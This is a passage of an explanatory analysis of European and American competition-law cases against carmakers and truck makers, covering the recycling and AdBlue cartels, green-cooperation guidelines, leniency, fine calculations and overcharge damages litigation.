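On 1 April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) about €458 million for colluding over both duties from 29 May 2002 to 4 September 2017, according to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million over end-of-life vehicles recycling*. The companies included Volkswagen, BMW, Renault/Nissan and Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Citroën and Opel. EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling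 cartel* reported that ACEA's share was €500,000. Mercedes-Benz avoided a €35 million fine because it had revealed the cartel, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million over end-of-life*. All the companies admitted taking part and settled.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced its own settlement the same day and fined ten manufacturers and two trade associations a total of £77.7 million. The manufacturers were BMW, Ford, Jaguar Land Rover, Peugeot Citroën, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Renault, Toyota, Vauxhall and Volkswagen. Mercedes-Benz again escaped a fine because it was the informant.

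The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) describes two agreements, the first of which concerned advertising. Manufacturers agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required, even when they were. From 14 June 2007 they also agreed not to advertise how much recycled material their new cars contained, though Renault did not join this part. Jaguar Land Rover joined the advertising agreement in September 2008, six years after the others.

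The second agreement, which ran in Britain from April 2004 to May 2018, was about paying for recycling. Dismantlers earn money from scrap metal and used parts, but the amount depends on the price of scrap. The manufacturers agreed not to pay them anything per car, so a dismantler could not negotiate a fee with one manufacturer by pointing to what another paid.

The agreed price of zero may also have affected how manufacturers designed cars. A manufacturer that pays for dismantling can save money by making its cars easier to take apart, but one that pays nothing has no such incentive. Together, the two agreements removed the chance to win buyers through better recycling and to save money on dismantling.

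About £62 million of the British fines were for the advertising agreement. The CMA bases fines on sales in the affected market, and the market for new cars is much larger than the business of recycling old ones, which was the market affected by the other agreement. The settling companies gave up their right to appeal the British decision. BMW and Volkswagen had earlier gone to court over the CMA's power to demand documents from companies abroad, and the CMA reported that they withdrew those appeals in June 2025.

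### ACEA as organiser

The manufacturers wrote down their advertising agreement in a document they called the "ELV Charta", after the abbreviation for end-of-life vehicles. Some also called it a "gentleman's agreement". Its purpose was to "avoid a competitive race", according to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*.

The manufacturers usually discussed these matters in ACEA's working group on recycling. They had lawful reasons to meet there, since they all had to comply with the same new rules. But ACEA also chaired meetings and stepped in when a manufacturer broke the terms. The manufacturers challenged each other over breaches too, and the British trade association, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, settled a handful of disputes.

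Rivals in a cartel can find it hard to accuse each other of cheating, since each has its own cars to sell. An association that represents all of them can act as a neutral party and make the complaint itself. Its staff also stay in touch with every member from year to year, which must have helped the agreement last fifteen years.

### Why silence can be enough

Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year at a profit of €1,500 each, or €1.5 billion in total (the figures are invented). Making its cars easier to recycle would cost €20 per car. If it can advertise the improvement and sells 2% more cars as a result, its profit rises to about €1.51 billion. The manufacturers wanted to avoid the race that would follow, as in the contest over bigger AdBlue tanks, in which rivals make the same improvement and each company ends up with about €1.48 billion.

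If nobody may advertise, the first carmaker's profit falls straight to €1.48 billion, because it bears the cost and wins no customers. It therefore has no commercial reason to build the better car, although no rule stops it. Buyers can see how often a car needs AdBlue, but even after owning it they cannot tell what share of it will be recyclable in fifteen years.

The manufacturers could have dealt with exaggerated environmental claims by agreeing on a way to measure recycled content instead of staying silent about it. An international standard for this already existed, and two Ford employees told the CMA that some manufacturers used it, so those companies had figures they could have published.

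The effect of the agreement not to advertise is unknown. The CMA made no finding on it, and said only that the agreement could have influenced buyers' choices and may have weakened the incentive to invest. Some cars were more than 85% recyclable anyway, so manufacturers had other reasons to improve them. If buyers did not care about recycling, the agreement made little difference to them. But the manufacturers themselves talked of a race, which suggests that they expected advertising to win customers.

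### What each arrangement needed

The table compares the two schemes part by part. The American column lists allegations by the government and the states, except for the patent licence, which the decree confirms.

| | American smog case | Advertising agreement in the recycling case |
|---|---|---|
| Patent pool | Free use of each other's patents from 1955 | None |
| Common date | One installation date for all | None; the silence had no planned end |
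| Silence | Limits on publicity about research | No claims above the legal minimum or, from 2007, about recycled content |
| Trade association | Administered the licence and hosted technical panels | Chaired meetings and intervened over breaches |

The alleged American scheme needed more parts because it had to hold back a physical device. Without the patent pool, a company with its own patented device would have been tempted to launch it early, since its rivals could not have copied it. The companies also needed limits on publicity, because regulators who learned that a device was ready might have made it compulsory. The common date served the same purpose as the truck makers' 1998 promise on Euro III, but the American companies allegedly also coordinated the research that came before it.

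The recycling agreement needed only a promise not to make certain claims about recycling in advertisements and a place to discuss breaches. Rivals could easily check compliance because advertisements are public. A breach also did less damage than an early launch, because a carmaker could withdraw an advertisement the following week. When one truck maker launched Euro IV trucks early, hauliers learned that the technology was available, and its rivals could not reverse that.

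Renault did not join the promise about recycled material, which shows that such an agreement can last without including every manufacturer. Renault was free to advertise its figures, but buyers would have had no figures from the other manufacturers to compare them with.

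## Where competition law separates technical cooperation from collusion

German carmakers agreed on both the size of the AdBlue tank and the shape of its filler neck, but the European Commission fined them only for the agreement on tank size. The two agreements differed in how much room they left each company to make its cars better than its rivals'.

### How the Commission reasoned in 2021

Article 101(1)(b) prohibits agreements that limit technical development, so the Commission had to name something on which the carmakers could have competed. According to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021), it named how far a car cleans its exhaust beyond the legal requirement and how far it can go between AdBlue refills. Every maker had to meet the legal limit, so they could compete on cleaning only by beating it, and the companies had signalled that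 they would not do so.

The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object, so it did not have to prove effects. Its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), which cover agreements between rivals, give two grounds for that judgement. An agreement can qualify because long experience shows that its kind does harm, as with price fixing, or because a close look at its terms, aims and circumstances shows the harm. The AdBlue agreement fits the second ground better, since the case was the first of its kind.

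The EU courts want the Commission to interpret the category of restrictions "by object" strictly. But the Commission does not have to show a link between the companies' conduct and consumer prices, because rivals also compete on quality, variety and innovation. It also does not have to prove that the companies intended to harm competition.

The carmakers therefore gained nothing by pointing out that they had never fitted the small tanks. A restriction by object breaks the law even if nobody carries it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* notes. One practical reason for this rule is that effects are hard to prove. Suppose a maker that would have fitted a 30-litre tank learns that its rivals plan to fit 10 litres, and settles on 20. Its tank is twice the size its rivals planned, but a third smaller than it would have been. To prove that reduction, the Commission would have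 to know what the maker would have chosen alone. Even Alé-Chilet and colleagues, with data on most of the European car market, could offer only two widely different estimates.

Under the rule, the Commission also did not have to prove that buyers cared about cleaner exhaust, which the same economists doubted. If nobody would have paid for cleaning beyond the limit, the agreement had little competition to restrict. A carmaker could have argued this, because the Commission has to consider how the market works before it condemns an agreement by object. The argument would have been weaker for refill distances, which drivers do notice. The three groups instead settled and admitted the infringement, whereas Scania had contested its own case.

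### Could the engineers have known?

Vestager said the EU had never before had a cartel "whose purpose was to restrict the use of novel technology", Daily Sabah reported. The Commission cut all the fines by 20% for this reason. The cut saved BMW about €93 million, leaving it to pay €373 million.

BMW thought this far too little. In the company's statement on the day of the decision, Rebstock called the case "uncharted territory" and complained that the Commission had calculated the fine as it would for a classic cartel. The complaint is accurate, because the Commission's summary of the decision shows that the calculation included an "entry fee", a one-off amount equal to 16% of a year's relevant sales, to deter companies from joining cartels at all. The fining guidelines call for this fee in cases of price fixing, market sharing and limits on output, none of which the Commission had found.

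The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the Commission had previously imposed a symbolic fine or none for novel offences. For example, it did not fine Motorola in a case about mobile phone patents, because there was no EU precedent and national courts disagreed. The firm also saw a contradiction in discounting the fine for novelty while insisting that the conduct was illegal by its nature.

The Commission answered that point (b) names this conduct, so a company could read in the Treaty itself that it was illegal. Wolters Kluwer attributes the modest size of the discount to this reasoning. The Commission also states in its guidelines that it can find a restriction by object even where it has never condemned a similar agreement.

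This answers only part of the objection. An engineer in 2009 could have learned from the Treaty that rivals must not limit technical development, but not whether a common tank size was such a limit or an ordinary specification. Every specification rules something out, as a standard filler neck rules out all others. Wolters Kluwer considers the dividing line clear, because companies may cooperate but may not limit the full potential of a technology. That distinction would have been little help to someone choosing a tank, since a tank of any size limits how much AdBlue a car can carry.

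The objection is much weaker for the signals about over-fulfilment, because carmakers do not improve any pump, nozzle or bottle by telling each other that they will not beat the legal limit. The American consent decree of 1969 had already barred carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls, so the idea that such an understanding might be illegal was not new.

### The eight kinds of cooperation that the Commission left alone

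The carmakers received more practical guidance on the day of the decision, in the letter from the European Commission's competition department. In it, Director-General Olivier Guersent listed eight other ways they had cooperated on SCR and gave reasons for not investigating these further. The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department saw no reason to investigate further |
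|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each maker entered its own data for each model, and sharing the platform did not appear to make SCR less effective |
| Focused joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each maker stayed free to develop and sell other kinds of SCR and other ways of removing NOx |
| Standardised the AdBlue filler neck | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, which saves money, and the neck did not appear to affect cleaning |
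| Wrote joint specifications for SCR parts | These set minimum quality requirements, each maker could ask for more, and they did not appear to restrict how well SCR works |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can supply one fluid for all diesel cars with liquid SCR, with no apparent harm to cleaning |
| Discussed how cars warn drivers to refill | Buyers did not appear to choose a car by its warnings, and similar warnings can help drivers who change cars |
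| Discussed building a refill network | Cars with SCR need somewhere to refill, and the makers could share demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form |
| Prepared common positions on future emissions laws | The makers could try to influence legislation, but not use the talks to coordinate what they did in the market |

In several of these cases the department asked whether a company could still do better than the group. For example, if five makers tell suppliers that an injector must last at least 200,000 km (an invented figure), any of them can still order one that lasts 300,000 km. The focus on liquid SCR was a bigger commitment, because engineers who work on one method have less time for others. The department accepted it because no maker had promised to give up the alternatives.

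The department also asked whether the common choice affected how well cars cleaned their exhaust. The shape of the filler neck has no effect, since it is the same however much AdBlue a car injects, but tank size does because it limits how much AdBlue a car can use between refills.

Refill warnings and refill distances both concern when a driver has to top up. The department thought that buyers were unlikely to choose one diesel over another for its warning light, so discussing it did little to reduce competition between makers. But the Commission treated the refill distance, which affects how convenient a car is to own, as something on which makers should compete.

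The condition on demand data only partly protects each maker's plans, and it protects them better when more companies contribute. Suppose three carmakers expect their customers to buy 40, 30 and 20 million litres of AdBlue a year, and an outsider adds up the figures and shares only the total of 90 million. No maker sees another's estimate, but the first can subtract its own 40 million and learn that the other two expect 50 million between them. If there were only two makers, each could work out the other's exact figure.

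Joint lobbying is the hardest kind of cooperation to keep within legal limits. Wilson Sonsini quoted Vestager as saying that "one is also allowed to lobby together". But before makers jointly tell legislators that the industry cannot meet a new limit until a certain year, they may tell each other when they could meet it. The truck makers used this kind of information to coordinate their launches. To limit this risk, the American decree required the regulator's permission for such joint statements. The European letter allows the joint position and forbids only its misuse, which outsiders would find much harder to detect.

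### Could the tank agreement have been exempted?

Companies can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove that it meets all four conditions. One condition is that less restrictive means could not have achieved the same benefit. The tank agreement would have failed this condition because, although small tanks save space and fuel, any carmaker could have fitted one without an agreement with its rivals.

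The agreement might have come closer to meeting another condition, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. The Commission uses "consumers" to mean the people who buy the product, and Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that car buyers gained from the agreement. Most of the people whose health it harmed were not customers, so this condition does not protect them.

The same condition makes it harder to justify an agreement to clean exhaust better. The Commission accepts three kinds of benefit to consumers:

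- They may get a better or cheaper product, such as vegetables that taste better because farmers grew them with organic fertiliser.
- They may value the good that their purchase does to others and be willing to pay for it, as when they choose a washing liquid that pollutes water less.
- They may share in a benefit to society as a whole, such as cleaner air, whether or not they would have paid for it.

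For the last kind of benefit, only the part that reaches the product's own consumers counts. Cleaner air from cleaner fuel can count because the drivers who buy the fuel also breathe the air. People in Europe who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton do not live where the cotton grows, so the cleaner water there counts only if they would pay extra for it.

Suppose instead that carmakers had agreed to fit larger tanks and clean more of the exhaust, reversing the effects that the economists estimated. In the lower scenario, buyers would have lost €0.52 billion and the health benefit would have been €2.18 billion. Buyers would have needed about a quarter of that benefit to make up for their loss, and about the same share in the higher scenario. But people who buy new diesels make up much less than a quarter of the population. Unless they were willing to pay for other people's cleaner air, the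 agreement would probably have failed under competition law, even though society would have gained about four times what buyers lost.

The Commission's example of a green agreement that would probably qualify avoids this difficulty because the customers save money. Washing machine producers with almost the whole market agree to stop selling their least efficient models, which make up 35% of sales. A buyer who would have chosen one pays at least €40 to €70 more for a better machine. The average buyer recovers the extra cost in one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, and the machines last at least five years. The producers had already tried advertising, but it failed because buyers found it hard to weigh future savings against a higher price. Under the agreement, the producers still compete on price and innovation.

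An agreement is also harder to justify where the law already requires each company to act. The Commission then considers joint restrictions unnecessary for compliance, though companies may need them to reach a standard substantially above the legal one. Joint restrictions may also help when the first company to launch a green product has to pay to educate buyers, who then buy from its competitors.

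### The conditions for green standards

Most companies that set a green standard would rather not have to prove all this. In the guidelines the Commission describes a "soft safe harbour", a set of conditions under which a sustainability standard is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. The standard has to meet all six:

1. The companies develop it openly, and any interested competitor can take part.
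2. They do not oblige outsiders to comply with it.
3. They may bind themselves to it, but each stays free to apply a higher standard.
4. They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Outsiders can adopt it later on fair terms.
6. Either it does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants together have no more than 20% of any market affected.

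*Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) called it a "step change" that companies can bind themselves to a minimum and still use the safe harbour. A standard that fails one of the safe harbour's conditions is not automatically suspect, but the Commission has to examine it individually.

In one of the Commission's examples, breakfast cereal makers sell half-empty boxes because big boxes look like better value. They agree to cut the excess packaging from about 15% to no more than 3%. They cannot rely on the 20% limit because every producer in the market takes part, but wholesale prices fall by about 0.5% and any producer may use even less packaging. The agreement meets all six conditions.

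The Commission rules out some agreements even if they have a green purpose. It treats an agreement to limit technological development to the legal minimum as a restriction by object, citing the AdBlue case. It takes the same view of agreements between rivals on how to pass the cost of a green standard on to customers. The truck makers did something similar when they agreed on a range of charges for Euro III. Rivals also may not pressure other companies to stop selling products that fall short of the standard.

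If the companies show that their agreement's main aim is sustainability, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission must examine its effects. The Commission will not do this if the sustainability aim disguises a cartel.

### Asking before agreeing

The carmakers received their guidance letter seven years after their agreement ended. In 2022 the Commission made it easier for companies to ask in advance about new kinds of cooperation, but for almost three years nobody seems to have brought it a sustainability plan, according to De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025). The Commission issued its first two letters under the new rules on 9 July 2025.

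BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial group ThyssenKrupp were among the companies that had asked for one of them. They wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to patents that a car needs to use standards such as 5G. The American decree had banned carmakers from valuing outsiders' patents together. Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) reported that the Commission had no objection, provided that the group accounts for no more than 15% of total demand for the patents, other carmakers and parts suppliers can join, and patent holders may refuse to negotiate with it. Phone makers and others also need these patents, so their owners have plenty of other customers, whereas the inventor of a pollution device for cars in the 1950s could sell only to carmakers.

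The other letter concerned port operators that wanted to replace their diesel container-moving vehicles with electric ones. They planned to pool part of their orders and agree on minimum technical specifications, partly because chargers from different suppliers did not work together. The Commission accepted the plan on condition that each operator can still buy independently, and that they cap the pooled volume and exchange only the sensitive information they need. These conditions resemble those of the 2021 letter.

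The companies in both cases asked the Commission for guidance in December 2024 and waited about seven months, according to Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory*. The guidance letters are not legally binding, but the Commission will not investigate while the circumstances stay the same. Engineers cannot wait seven months for guidance on every component, but a group planning a common tank for a whole generation of cars could have waited that long.

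### When the government suspects a green agreement

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, to keep reducing their cars' greenhouse gas emissions beyond what the weaker national standards the Trump administration was planning would require. By September the Justice Department had opened an antitrust investigation, as JURIST's *DOJ investigating automakers over California emissions agreement* (2019) reported.

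Officials wanted to know whether the four companies had agreed among themselves on the outlines of their emissions deal with California, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ drops antitrust probe of auto makers in CA emissions deal*. In a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) said it had investigated whether competitors had an agreement with each other, not whether each had one with California, and called this "a key distinction".

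The distinction is sound because a carmaker that accepts a regulator's terms by itself has made its own decision, even if three rivals accept the same terms the next day. If the four had first agreed among themselves how much cleaner their cars would be, they would have made one joint decision instead of four separate ones, and they could have set the target lower than some of them would have accepted alone.

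The department closed the case on 7 February 2020 without taking action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*). It had not found that the companies' conduct broke the law, according to AP's *Feds End CA-Auto Antitrust Probe*.

Critics thought the government had never been worried about competition. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called the closing of the probe a big loss for the president and his "weaponization of federal agencies", according to The Japan Times' *Trump administration closes antitrust probe carmakers emissions pact* (2020). The administration had dismissed the carmakers' emissions pact as a "PR stunt". *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe Against Automakers That Sided With California* (Davenport, 2020), in the New York Times, described the investigation as part of a series of "seemingly retributive" actions against California.

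The timing supports the critics, though it does not prove a motive. The investigation became public within two months of the deal, in the same month that the administration declared that California could not set its own vehicle emissions standards. The investigation also raised a real legal question.

A stronger antitrust concern arose with heavy trucks in 2023, when Daimler Truck, International Motors, PACCAR and Volvo, which control up to 99% of the American market, joined California's regulator in the Clean Truck Partnership. They agreed to follow the state's rules limiting truck sales and greenhouse gas emissions. This time the makers and their trade association had an agreement "with one another" as well as with the state, according to the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025). De Brauw adds that they could monitor each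 other and hold each other to the rules. The *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) describes the partnership as an agreement to reduce the output of trucks with combustion engines.

The commission closed its investigation in August 2025 after the makers acknowledged that the partnership was unenforceable and promised to sell trucks independently, according to Nelson Mullins' *FTC Closes Antitrust Investigation Into Pact Between Truck OEMs and California Regulators* (2025). They also promised not to commit themselves again to limits that a state has no authority to impose. The commission did not rule on whether the makers had broken the law.

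European makers could not rely on a regulator's approval for protection either. Under the EU guidelines, companies remain liable for an anti-competitive agreement that public authorities only encouraged, and avoid liability only if the authorities required it or reinforced its effect. The guidelines do not treat an agreement to limit output as a sustainability standard, so a European version of the truck partnership would have been outside the safe harbour.

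### A minimum tank and a maximum tank

Suppose three carmakers, each deciding alone, would choose AdBlue tanks of 12, 18 and 26 litres. They consider two possible agreements, one setting a minimum tank size of 16 litres and the other a maximum of 16 litres. The table shows the resulting tank sizes and, in brackets, the most NOx each car could remove per kilometre if it has to go 20,000 km between refills.

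| | Separate decisions | At least 16 litres | No more than 16 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 12 litres (0.32 g) | 16 litres (0.43 g) | 12 litres (0.32 g) |
| Maker B | 18 litres (0.49 g) | 18 litres (0.49 g) | 16 litres (0.43 g) |
| Maker C | 26 litres (0.70 g) | 26 litres (0.70 g) | 16 litres (0.43 g) |

The minimum changes only the smallest tank. C can still advertise the cleanest exhaust or the fewest refills, and B can still try to catch up. The maximum leaves A's tank unchanged and takes away C's advantage. A has less reason to improve because it no longer has to fear that a rival will fit a bigger tank.

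The minimum could qualify for the safe harbour if the makers adopted it openly, let others join and did not share their plans for individual models. If they had more than 20% of the market, they would also have to show that prices did not rise significantly. At the economists' figure of €42 per litre, A's four extra litres would cost €168 per car. A minimum of 30 litres would be harder to defend, because the average car in the study had a 16-litre tank, and enlarging it would cost €588 and reduce luggage space.

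An agreed maximum tank size would be a restriction by object if it limited exhaust cleaning to what the law required, as in the AdBlue case. The companies would have to justify it under Article 101(3) and explain why a maker that wanted a small tank could not fit one without an agreement.

A minimum tank size can still be a poor standard, because a maker whose cars need less AdBlue, as BMW said its cars did, would have to fit a bigger tank than necessary. A limit on tailpipe emissions on the road would let each company choose its own equipment. The Commission notes that many sustainability standards set only a goal.

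The makers could also treat the minimum as a maximum without changing its wording. If B and C signal that they see no reason to go above 16 litres, all three can settle there, and their cars will pollute more than if the makers had decided separately. The German carmakers did something similar when they signalled to each other that they would not try to do better than the legal limit.

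## How the agreements came to light and what they cost the companies

The European Commission learned of both the truck cartel and the carmakers' tank agreement from a member that wanted to escape the fine.

| | Trucks | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| First application for immunity | 20 September 2010 (MAN) | 9 December 2015 (Daimler) |
| Later applications | Three, starting on 28 January 2011 | 4 July 2016 (Volkswagen) |
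| Inspections | 18 to 21 January 2011 | October 2017 |
| First formal charges | 20 November 2014 | 5 April 2019 |
| Decision | 19 July 2016 (27 September 2017 for Scania) | 8 July 2021 |

### The truck makers

MAN received conditional immunity on 17 December 2010, three months after it applied. Inspectors began four days of searches a month later. The General Court removed the informant's name from its account of the immunity dates, but the Commission has said that MAN revealed the cartel.

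On 28 January 2011, ten days after the searches began, another maker asked the Commission for immunity or, failing that, a reduced fine. Two more makers followed. The Commission gives larger reductions to companies that come forward sooner.

After the Commission sent out its charges in November 2014, the makers asked informally about settling, and all of them, including Scania, said they were willing to discuss it. Five then made formal settlement requests, but Scania did not. It therefore gave up the 10% settlement reduction, about €88 million on its fine of €880.5 million. Its refusal also hurt the other makers, because the Commission had to write a full decision setting out its evidence, and a truck buyer later used that decision against them in court.

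### The carmakers

According to the European Commission's summary of its decision, both informants had applied for leniency more than a year before the searches of October 2017. Some accounts instead place the carmakers' confessions after the inspectors arrived.

Daimler had been facing charges in the truck case for a year when it reported the tank agreement. A company under investigation for one cartel has good reason to search its files for others it could be the first to report. The dates are consistent with Daimler having done this, but they do not prove it.

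Der Spiegel revealed the carmakers' working groups to the public in July 2017, three months before the inspectors' searches. This gave BMW, the only one of the three companies that had not applied for leniency, time to prepare.

According to Rebstock, BMW later said that applying for leniency was "not an option". Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* reports that the carmakers also told the Commission they had organised their "circle of five" meetings to avoid problems with competition law. An offer of immunity works best on companies that know they have broken the law, because those that believe their meetings are ordinary engineering see no reason to confess.

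BMW contested the case at first. It twice asked for further documents in autumn 2019, but an official who oversees the fairness of such cases refused both times, according to the European Commission's *Sprawozdanie końcowe urzędnika przeprowadzającego spotkanie wyjaśniające* (2021), the Polish version of that official's final report. All three groups replied to the charges that December. In February 2021 the Commission offered them a settlement, and after five weeks of talks they accepted the narrower case that led to the decision.

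### The fines

| Company | Fine | Reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF (trucks) | €2.93 billion in total | 10% each for settling, and more for those that supplied evidence |
| MAN (trucks) | None | Immunity |
| Scania (trucks) | €880.5 million | None for settling |
| Volkswagen group (cars) | €502 million | 20% for the novelty of the case, 45% for its evidence, 10% for settling |
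| BMW (cars) | €373 million | 20% for novelty, 10% for settling |
| Daimler (cars) | None, instead of about €727 million | Immunity |

The truck fines add up to €3.81 billion and the car fines to €875 million.

To calculate the fines, the Commission started with each company's sales of new diesel cars with SCR in 2013, the last full year of the agreement. It multiplied 16% of those sales by 5.27, the length of the agreement in years, then added an "entry fee" of another 16% of one year's sales. The Commission's summary did not include BMW's sales, but working backwards from its fine gives about €516 million.

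| Step | BMW (millions of euros) |
|---|---|
| Sales of SCR diesels in 2013 | 516 |
| 16% of sales × 5.27 years | 435 |
| Entry fee, 16% of sales | 83 |
| Total before reductions | 518 |
| After 20% off for novelty | 414 |
| After 10% off for settling | 373 |

The Commission takes the second reduction from what is left after the first, so BMW saved 28% rather than 30%. For Volkswagen, the Commission followed its settlement rules and added the 10% for settling to the 45% for evidence, for a total of 55%. Volkswagen's fine was about €1,116 million before those two reductions. If it had settled without informing, it would have paid 90% of that, or about €1,005 million, so coming forward halved what it paid even though Daimler had done so first.

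The choice of 2013 as the reference year kept these fines down, because Euro 6 was not yet binding and many diesels still had no SCR. BMW's fine before reductions was about equal to one year's sales of the cars concerned, but those cars were only a small part of its business.

### How courts estimate an overcharge

None of the truck fines went to the trucks' buyers, who had to sue for compensation. MAN's immunity did not protect it from these lawsuits. One of the largest cases is before the Amsterdam District Court (2026), in which hundreds of buyers transferred their claims to Retail Cartel Damage Claims (CDC), a company that pursues such claims together.

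The makers first argued that CDC had sued too late. They said the five-year period for bringing a claim began in March 2011, when the press reported MAN's confession, and ended in March 2016. That deadline would have fallen four months before the Commission found that there was a cartel. The court held that the period began on 7 April 2017, when the Commission published a summary of its decision. CDC sued three months later.

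CDC also had to answer Scania's earlier objection that bargaining breaks the link between list prices and final prices. It relied on a report by the economists Joseph Harrington and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, who reasoned that because the cartel was secret even within each company, salespeople and dealers mistook a collusive rise in list prices for a rise in costs and bargained as usual from a higher starting point. The Amsterdam court found this convincing. The theory fits Germany less well, because some employees of the makers' subsidiaries there exchanged the prices themselves, though they were not necessarily the people who negotiated with hauliers.

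To measure the overcharge, both sides' economists compared prices during the cartel with prices after it. A plain comparison would mislead, because trucks and costs changed over the years. The economists therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a price:

price = effect of the truck's features + effect of costs + effect of demand + effect of the cartel

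The last term applies only to trucks sold while the cartel was influencing prices. In an invented example, the average truck cost €90,000 during the cartel and €88,000 afterwards, but better equipment and more expensive steel added €5,000 to the later price. Without collusion, a comparable truck would have cost €83,000 during the cartel years, so the overcharge was €7,000 rather than the €2,000 difference between the average prices.

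The €7,000 overcharge is 8.4% of the €83,000 the buyer would have paid without the cartel, or 7.8% of the €90,000 the buyer did pay. Experts quote both percentages. CDC's experts, Schinkel and his colleague Huberts, estimated the average overcharge at 8.3% to 11.5% of the price without a cartel, or 7.7% to 10.3% of the price paid.

### Why the experts disagreed

The makers' experts found little or no overcharge, partly because of the data they used. Their analyses covering several countries used more than 200,000 sales each on average, but each expert had data on only one maker's trucks. Schinkel and Huberts used far fewer purchases, 4,873 drawn from about 95,600 and checked by hand, but included all the cartel's brands and allowed for thirteen features of each truck.

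The makers wanted separate estimates for each brand and country because truck prices had moved differently across them. Schinkel replied that the head offices had raised list prices across Europe, and that looking too closely at each brand and country would miss this wider pattern. The court found this reasonable. It also noted that several of the makers' own experts had combined data from up to five countries.

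The other big dispute was about costs. The makers' experts used costs from company records, which are more detailed than the public indices for metals, wages and electricity that CDC's side used. But a cartel can affect the costs in those records. A Norwegian court found that Volvo's cost figures included a "Price Management Surcharge", which was not a cost. If such a surcharge rises with prices, the regression attributes the price rise to costs, and the cartel seems to have had no effect. A company protected from competition may also let its real costs rise, with the same result.

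More data alone would not have settled how much truck buyers were overcharged. In a British case over DAF's trucks, both sides' experts used DAF's records, but the buyers' experts found overcharges of about 10% and 11%, while DAF's expert found almost none.

CDC's estimate also has weak points. When Schinkel and Huberts ran their analysis on a larger set of 26,304 trucks, whose details nobody had checked by hand, the estimated overcharge fell to 6.3%. They also concluded from the price data that the cartel began to lose its effect on 28 June 2010, and linked this to MAN's application for immunity that summer. The General Court dates the application to 20 September, almost three months later. The application therefore cannot explain a change in June, though MAN may have changed its behaviour while preparing it.

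The Amsterdam court accepted their analysis as a sound basis and set the overcharge at 7%, a little below their main result, without explaining how it arrived at that number. It also accepted that the cartel had kept prices inflated until 30 May 2013, more than two years after the cartel ended, because makers kept using their old price lists until Euro VI.

### The awards so far

| Court | Buyers' experts | Makers' experts | Court's figure |
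|---|---|---|---|
| Competition Appeal Tribunal, United Kingdom, February 2023 | 9.95% for Royal Mail, 11.1% for BT | Close to zero | 5% |
| Borgarting Court of Appeal, Norway, March 2025 | 20% to 30% | Little, none or below zero | 10% in Norway, 5% in Sweden and Slovakia |
| Amsterdam District Court, April 2026 | 7.7% to 10.3% | None or almost none | 7% |

The British tribunal thought it "inconceivable" that DAF had not expected the cartel to raise the prices customers paid. But it found serious flaws in the data and set the figure using a "broad axe", the English legal term for a reasoned estimate of losses that nobody can prove exactly. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in February 2024.

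In Norway the state-owned postal group Posten sued, and the court heard 18 economists over 34 days. Wolters Kluwer's *Truck Manufacturers Ordered to Pay Damages of 10% in Landmark Norwegian Ruling*, which Posten's law firm wrote, explains how the judges reached their figures. The judges thought Posten's economists had probably overestimated the effect, and gave the makers' analyses little weight. They combined the statistics with economic theory, studies of other cartels and the Commission's evidence. The 10% damages apply to the value of the chassis, so the figure is not directly comparable with a percentage of the whole price. The ruling is final because Norway's Supreme Court declined to hear the makers' appeals.

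The Norwegian courts made the companies give Posten the Commission's original charges and confidential versions of its decisions, which few claimants get to see. The judges concluded from these documents that the cartel was more serious than the companies had admitted. The Commission objected that disclosure on this scale could harm its enforcement. Companies may hesitate to confess if buyers can later use the case file against them.

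German courts have mostly dealt with earlier stages of such claims. In December 2023 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, accepted that judges may infer some harm from the cartel's length. It reasoned that companies would hardly run such risks for fourteen years without a worthwhile return. In another case, the court was due to decide on 12 May 2026 whether buyers could bundle their claims. The buyers of about 70,000 trucks had assigned their claims to a company that would keep 33% of any award, according to DPA's *Germany's top court to rule in mass damages case against lorry makers* (2026). They wanted about €500 million, or some €7,100 per truck. A Munich court had declared the assignments void, but a higher court had disagreed.

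### Hauliers and their customers

The Amsterdam court has not yet awarded any money. It still has to decide which purchases count and what the buyers paid, and will not give a final judgment until the EU's Court of Justice rules on which country's law applies. DAF and Iveco have settled with CDC, and MAN and Scania have partly settled.

The court must also decide whether the hauliers bore the loss themselves. If a haulier paid €7,000 too much for a truck and recovered €4,000 through higher freight charges, it lost €3,000 and its customers lost €4,000. The makers say hauliers work on such thin margins that they must have passed on nearly all of the overcharge. CDC's expert replied that a truck costs its owner the same however many loads it carries, so a haulier has no reason to charge more for each load.

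Both arguments rest on general economics, and the court found that neither settled the matter for every haulier. If the makers win this point, much of the overcharge may never be repaid. Unilever, Colgate-Palmolive and BASF have brought their own claims as customers of hauliers, but most customers lost too little on each delivery to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

### The claim for late technology

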